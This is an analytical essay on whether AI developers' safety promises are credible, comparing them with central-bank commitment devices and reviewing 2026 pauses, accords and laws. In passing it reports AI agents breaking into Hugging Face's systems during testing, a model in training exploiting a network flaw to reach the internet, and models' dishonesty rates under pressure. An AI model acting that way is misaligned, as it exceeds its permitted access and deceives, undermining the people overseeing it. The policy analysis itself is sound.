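In 2023, METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling only if it believed the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers and admit that its own scaling was no longer safe.

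Anthropic couldn't honestly have said this in February 2026, since Karnofsky didn't think the catastrophic risk from existing systems was high. He considered keeping the old policy until the clause applied, but leaned against it. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, the Roadmap and the old list of safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to tell them to ignore the list. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. He thought other developers would instead learn that they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient. He also thought that a change at the last moment would look worse, and that this moment might come fairly soon.

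Anthropic changed the rule before the clause could apply, so it never had to make the admission that METR had intended as a deterrent. But an early change gives people time to adjust. Although Anthropic's revision took effect the day it was published, no model had yet reached the thresholds that worried Karnofsky.

### The critics' replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his account, replied that replacing if-then commitments with milestones broke a promise in a meaningful way. He was the critic whom Anthropic's employees had told that the policy bound them to the mast, in contrast to vaguer assurances that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the state of AI capabilities. He had repeatedly told them that protecting the model weights against state hackers was unachievable, and says they dismissed his objections. He therefore saw the revision as confirming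 what Anthropic should have known from the start.

Habryka also disputes the claimed success in preventing jailbreaks. He estimates that someone can break any current model's safeguards with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay a group serious about building a biological weapon. He says he has spent only about five hours on the question and may have missed progress inside the companies.

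Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of waiting until a launch forced it. But he also thought it had broken promises people had relied on, and that having good reasons didn't exempt it from the consequences. He pointed out that this was the second time, because many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier. The critics complained that Anthropic had gained trust by making a commitment and then treated it as open to revision. They mostly didn't ask Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

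Competition fits version 3.0 best of the four reasons for dropping a promise, because Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause depends on rivals continuing. New information explains less, since the main obstacles were foreseeable. Kydland and Prescott's problem may also have played a part, because Anthropic gained from the policy early, while the drawbacks of a pause lay in the future. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. But nobody has shown that Anthropic dropped the promise because these recruits had already acted on it.

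### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

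Competition was also the reason for this revision, but OpenAI announced the exception before using it, so people could discount the promise accordingly. OpenAI would lose less by using the exception than it would under METR's proposal, because it would have to disclose the adjustment but not say that its own work had become unsafe. It would also judge whether each condition was met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, with oversight from a board committee.

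### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put a number on honesty in its risk management framework of August 2025. It would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise gives as true. The model card for Grok 4, published that month, reported 43 percent. The card for Grok 4.1, published in November, reported 46 percent for one version and 49 for the other. With about a thousand questions, chance alone can shift the result by a point or two, so the second version only just passed.

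By these figures, xAI kept its promise, but its current model already met the threshold when xAI set it. xAI could therefore release a less honest model without breaking the rule. A central bank could likewise keep its inflation target by setting it well above current inflation.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. Six months later OpenAI paused part of its work, citing its framework. It held back work several more times that autumn, and so did Anthropic.

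| Date in 2026 | What the developer held back | For how long | Whether a published rule called for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Until each part met them | Yes, in outline |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | No specific rule |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | No specific rule |
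| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | No specific rule |
| September 28 | Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | No published threshold |
| November 30 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No |

The framework's highest risk level is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point to work out further safeguards. *OpenAI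 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

This is the best evidence that a developer will follow a rule it wrote beforehand. OpenAI acted on suspicion, without waiting for proof, which avoided the long period of ambiguity that Karnofsky had described at Anthropic. But the rule specified only when to act. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore wrote the detailed security requirements when the threshold was already close, and decided for itself which parts of the work met them. Some training and testing of Astra continued.

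OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility.

The two-week pause is harder to trace to a rule. It affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown both to Astra and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the pause to a commitment to intervene when models advance faster than the company can make them safe. That commitment sets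 no threshold, so OpenAI had to judge at the time how long and how broad the pause should be. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that OpenAI didn't answer when reporters asked when the two weeks had begun, which makes it hard to tell how much work stopped.

OpenAI spent money and lost research time, but outsiders can't calculate how much. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and a good deal of engineering work. It estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Forlini cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and it doesn't include the delay.

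OpenAI also said that it would tighten the framework by extending it to cover training as well as release. This looks like a response to new information. The July incident had shown that a model can do damage before release, and the framework had left gaps in how OpenAI handled models during research.

### The September stop and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20 a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, staff were expected to pause a suspicious activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Those procedures covered the run that had gone wrong. OpenAI also chose to stop the others, which was probably expensive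 because it affected the models it would sell next.

Eight days later it emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. The framework's published levels describe what a model can do, but the concern here was what it might do without permission, so this decision too was a judgement. OpenAI gave up or postponed the revenue from a finished product, which a company under commercial pressure would normally be very reluctant to do.

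By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for the next step. Safety cases could turn some of these judgements into a procedure, although OpenAI would still be assessing its own arguments.

Karnofsky was therefore too pessimistic about whether developers would stop at all, but his prediction may still hold for the longer pauses he had in mind. Two of OpenAI's training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, whereas he thought the old Anthropic policy might require pauses lasting years. Some of OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that had become public, when carrying on would have damaged its reputation too.

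### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had recently raised the standard of security and alignment it required before training its next generation of models. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

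Anthropic was now delaying alone, although no rule required it and it had given up its promise to pause alone nine months earlier. This partly supports Karnofsky, who had argued that a company free to choose could still do the right thing. It also shows why critics wanted the rule, because Anthropic chose the standard, the date and the length of the delay, and could have chosen not to delay at all.

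Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of lost progress would equal about three months of progress the year before. But a delay in pretraining doesn't necessarily set a company back that far. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training. Another noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, which would have made a delay less risky for Anthropic.

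Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider knew the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and that it kept releasing products. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a company can be held liable for false statements to investors, but it doesn't show that the delay was expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the announcement.

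Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This resembles the 2023 promise, except that it depends on the company's own belief instead of a test. Mowshowitz asks in his newsletter, thezvi, why Amodei thinks that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong about this, and then stop. Anthropic will have to make a similar judgement on a smaller scale in January, since Amodei has said that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

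## What could bind an AI developer

Nobody outside Anthropic will be able to overrule it in January when it decides whether its safety work has gone far enough. To bind a developer, an arrangement has to give the decision to someone else or make breaking a promise cost more than it gains. In the game about customers' bank accounts, the developer gains 3 by expanding early, because it gets 9 instead of 6. If outsiders notice a breach with probability d and then impose a penalty F, the developer keeps its promise only if

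d × F ≥ 3

A penalty of 3 is enough if outsiders notice every breach. If they notice only one in three, the penalty has to be 9. It also has to stay in force when the developer tries to cancel it. McCallum doubted that the penalties in central bankers' contracts would stay in force.

### Published policies

A published safety policy resembles an announced inflation target with no penalty attached. The developer states its conditions, and outsiders trust it less if it doesn't follow them. Outsiders can see when the text changes, but usually only employees can see how the company tests its models or uses them internally. So outsiders are far more likely to notice when the company rewrites a promise than when it quietly ignores one.

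The company can undo its own policy. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a separate trust. This process prevents a single executive from quickly dropping a condition, but the company can still make any exception the board will accept.

A long notice period would bind a developer more tightly. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new monetary rules take effect. Suppose the developer promises that any weakening of its bank-account condition will take effect only after the government has had time to restore strict oversight. Announcing a weaker condition would then get it 3, the payoff under strict oversight, instead of 9, so it would have no reason to do so, even without a fine. But the government in that example needed two years to revive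 its licensing bill, which is a very long time in this industry. The developer could also delete the notice clause, unless someone else has the power to keep it in place.

### Boards and trusts

A developer can copy Rogoff's conservative central banker by giving power to people who care more about safety than its investors do. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The company must also notify them before taking certain major steps.

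The trustees influence releases through the directors they choose, rather than approving releases themselves, and they depend on the company for information about whether it has kept its conditions. The arrangement has no written exceptions, so the directors use their judgement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Similarly, the government in Lohmann's model can overrule the central banker if it accepts a penalty, which for the stockholders is the trouble of assembling the votes.

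The people a safety promise protects have no vote in the company that makes it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue them for neglecting that purpose. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and many of the buyers presumably invested to make money.

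Legal power over an AI developer may not be enough to bind it, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and had no duty to investors. On November 17 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman had agreed to return and most of the directors had agreed to leave. The dispute was not clearly about a safety condition, but a board that tried to stop a profitable release could face the same revolt.

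When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a release. That agreement would be harder for the company to undo than a policy of its own, because both attorneys general have an interest in enforcing it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI soon promised to match it.

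In the formula, evaluators raise d. They address the problem Stokey described in monetary policy, where people can't punish a breach they can't see. For example, an embedded evaluator could notice that a company had shortened the three months of testing on bank accounts, when no customer would know.

The comparison with banking exaggerates the evaluators' power. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and the supervisor can order it to change its conduct. An AI developer that invited its evaluators can end the arrangement, limit what they see, or ignore them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that access has already fallen short of what the companies promised, because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect. The promise of access therefore has an unwritten exception for trade secrets, and the company decides how far it extends.

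Supervisors with legal powers can also fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change a company's behavior unless it has to fix what they find and someone is clearly responsible for making it do so.

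A developer that pays its evaluators may influence them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes a framework Anthropic published in June 2026 that would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the framework includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Assignment would matter more than rating because companies could not choose their own evaluators.

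### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States lead a standards body for testing advanced models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September, according to Rubio-Licht. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival developers, including several Chinese companies, test each other's models before release.

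FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also has to approve FINRA's rules, which limits brokers' ability to write them to suit themselves. If membership in an AI body were voluntary, its strongest penalty would be expulsion, which might not deter a company that already wanted to leave.

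The closest monetary counterpart to a standards body for AI developers is the euro, because no member government can set interest rates or change the rules alone. A standards body would likewise take control of the tests away from individual developers. Its inspectors would see breaches, and it could define exceptions once for everyone, so that no company could invent one just before a launch. But a developer can leave a voluntary body much more easily than a country can leave the euro.

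### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, give an internal team the authority to check those controls, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

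Unlike New Zealand's agreements with its central bank governors, the accord contains no number anyone could check. It doesn't name a common auditor or require a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Whoever finds a breach will probably report it to the company's own board. The accord also lists no exceptions, and a company can make one whenever it wants.

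Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about the security of its models went unheeded months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal oversight team's warnings can be ignored in the same way, because the team can only warn people who may prefer not to listen.

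### State and European laws

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about such dangers.

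A developer that changes its framework before acting is in a much better position than one that breaches it. It has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The House bills of 2015 and 2017 would have treated the Fed's interest-rate formula in much the same way. Both approaches encourage public revisions instead of quiet breaches. This helps reputation constrain the developer, but it can still create any exception it is willing to explain.

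The largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest of these developers, since a company with revenue of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day. Walsh's charge on inflation worked because it matched the temptation to inflate. A fine that doesn't grow with the developer can't match the developer's temptation, although a public lawsuit by the state might hurt the developer more than the fine.

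The law also binds a developer only to the document it files. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore promise the public more than it promises the state, and break the public promise without violating the framework it filed.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a frontier safety law too. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that a federal draft published in June appears to borrow from all three states.

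The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies promise. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to write a safety framework, follow it, and send changes to the EU's AI Office. A signatory that abandons its framework loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

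A company can lobby for a weaker law, though it can't repeal one itself, and the federal government can override state laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

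Congress could do the same to laws already in force. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. A note from one of its sponsors in November would let more protective state laws stand. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, in place of the state rules, the bill would require frontier developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organizations.

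The bill would also create a power that the state laws lack. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would take the decision to stop away from the developer, as central bank independence took interest-rate decisions away from ministers. But a president who opposes slowing down could dismiss a commerce secretary who used the power, while the Fed's governors have more protection from dismissal.

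### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. Competition is the most common reason for dropping a promise, and this promise allows for it with a kind of escape clause that a rival's conduct triggers. Rivals are also the most likely to watch for a breach. But if they can't see one another's training runs, each may wrongly suspect cheating and use the exception.

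Competitors may also need legal permission to coordinate. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would require government support. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. An agreement among American developers would not cover Chinese ones, and Amodei accepted that this limits how far the Americans could slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as warning that Chinese projects would "pull ahead" if the Americans slowed by more than their lead.

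Han and colleagues modeled a promise of this kind, which takes effect only if both teams in a race agree to it. They calculated each team's average earnings per round in an example where a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and has a 50 percent chance of losing everything in a disaster.

| | If the rival is careful | If the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful team earns | 51 | 0.6 |
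| A careless team earns | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each team earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so each ends up with 38.5 when it could have had 51. This is the middle range of risk described earlier. A mutual promise alone doesn't change this, because a team can make the promise and then break it.

In the model, the sanction cuts a team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 once it has broken its word. If the careful team does the punishing, its own speed also falls, from 1 to 0.7 when the effect is small. In a race of 100 steps, the careful team then finishes after about 141 rounds and the cheater after about 197, so the cheater loses the prize. If punishing instead reduces the careful team's speed by a full unit, it stops and the cheater wins. The study also covers sanctions by an outside institution, which would spare the careful team this loss of speed.

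Voluntary promises with sanctions improved the outcome across the short races studied. They also don't require a regulator to know how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows when it is new.

The result comes from a simulated population of 100 teams that copy whichever strategy earns more. A disaster destroys only the careless team's own winnings, so in the model a 50 percent gain in speed justifies a one-in-four chance of disaster. People who might be hurt would disagree. The model also assumes that someone can slow a cheater down. A $1 million fine wouldn't slow a large developer, but suspending its training runs or cutting off its chip supply would.

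### Limits built into chips

The gold standard limited how many notes a central bank could issue. Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a comparable limit on AI. Their "hardwired pause" would stop production of chips that can train frontier models, while factories kept making chips that can only run approved models. Some of these chips would have a particular model's design and weights built into their circuits.

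The proposal depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it relies on mirrors from a single German company. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to hide. The proposal acknowledges that a small training run on one computer may be impossible to detect. But it estimates that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a cheating developer would have to disguise this as ordinary business throughout.

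A developer couldn't undo such a limit with a board vote. Governments could, but factories would need time to switch back, and other countries might notice. The authors argue that governments would keep the agreement because they are in a repeated game, where cheating now may lose them more later than it gains. Barro and Gordon make the same argument for low inflation, and both arguments are weaker if leaders are impatient. The limit would exempt internationally supervised research sites, where scientists could still use training chips for declared purposes.

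The main obstacle is the large stock of existing training chips, which governments would have to count and phase out. The paper also warns that companies with approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. Like Argentina's peg, a physical limit is hard to adjust after a surprise. If safety research suddenly made larger models safe, or if a country needed a better model to defend itself, the right chips wouldn't exist. The chip bills that Amodei supported in November aim to restrain China and wouldn't stop an American developer from breaking its own promises.

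### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

These devices help only if the promise they enforce is worth enforcing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two promises that supporters of slower development tend to make together: a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe each month, and a deadline for reaching each new level of capability, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether a regulator can keep both depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

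In the model, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half goes to capability, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers, and the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Catastrophe means permanently losing control of AI. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgements.

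The ceiling is about 1 percent a month, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, which makes 30 months in all. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

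He then constructs a policy that keeps them if safety research is at least about 69 percent as productive as assumed. For the first 12 months the developer does only safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month program using an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even at that lower productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

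The loss behind that 13 percent comes early. Customers get nothing for the first two years, and in the model much better services later make up for it. A regulator who had promised this would face two years of complaints from customers and investors before anyone saw a benefit. Gan assumes that the regulator can commit to the rule, so he doesn't ask whether it would survive that pressure. Better evidence would reduce the temptation to abandon it. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss would require only 7.5 months of research first, and the loss would be 4.1 percent.

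The percentages are only as reliable as the forecasters' judgements behind them, and the model represents the rival only as a fixed deadline. Gan's more durable result is that the two promises can conflict, so a regulator should say beforehand which one takes priority. The ceiling also allows more risk than it appears to, because a risk of 1 percent a month compounds to about 26 percent over 30 months.

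A ceiling is also hard to check, because someone has to estimate the danger itself. Gan compares it with rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power, such as a minimum of 25 percent for safety research. Outsiders can check those rules more easily, but the risk then varies with how productive the research turns out to be. Stokey's central bank faced a similar choice between the exchange rate and the money supply.

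### The proposals of November 30, 2026

In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess risks before training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models and could block dangerous ones, and the law would require embedded evaluators. A newly trained model that was significantly more powerful couldn't help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, though UA.News reports that the agency could extend this period and that safety work would have a narrow exception.

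The last part would slow development itself. Amodei prefers a ban on training or deploying models beyond a given capability without adequate safeguards, and a regulator would set the thresholds. This resembles New Zealand's arrangement, because the developer would choose how to meet a goal that someone else had set. The ban would also remove the weakness in Anthropic's policy, which lets the company judge whether it has met its own conditions. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

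OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, starting with proof that people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI wants all developers to follow the same standards, and cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason. It doesn't say who would enforce them.

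OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model finds the right continuation as hard to guess as one of four equally likely options, and a lower number is better. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. The result also depends on the test text, so a company near a threshold would have some room to pick a flattering method. Central banks don't calculate the inflation rate they are judged on, and an outside body would likewise have to measure perplexity the same way for every company.

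### Do the rules favor the companies that propose them?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written for their own benefit. In September he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their motive. Their pauses since then partly answer him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

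Evaluators, audits and risk reports cost about the same for a developer with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $50 billion, so the rules favor large companies. Exempting small companies delays this burden until they are becoming serious competitors. A threshold, on the other hand, stops the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. It would protect the leader only if it matched safeguards the leader already had, so it matters a great deal who sets it.

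The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas the public is watching this debate and distrusts the industry. But at least some of the drafting did happen out of sight. UA.News reports that in October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

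Other critics, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, think Amodei's plan is too weak and want to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Their ban resembles a law fixing inflation at zero. It would leave developers no discretion to abuse, but it would also forbid a system that later proved safe, and courts would have to decide when a model matches human abilities.

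Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take office in January. Trump still opposes federal legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.
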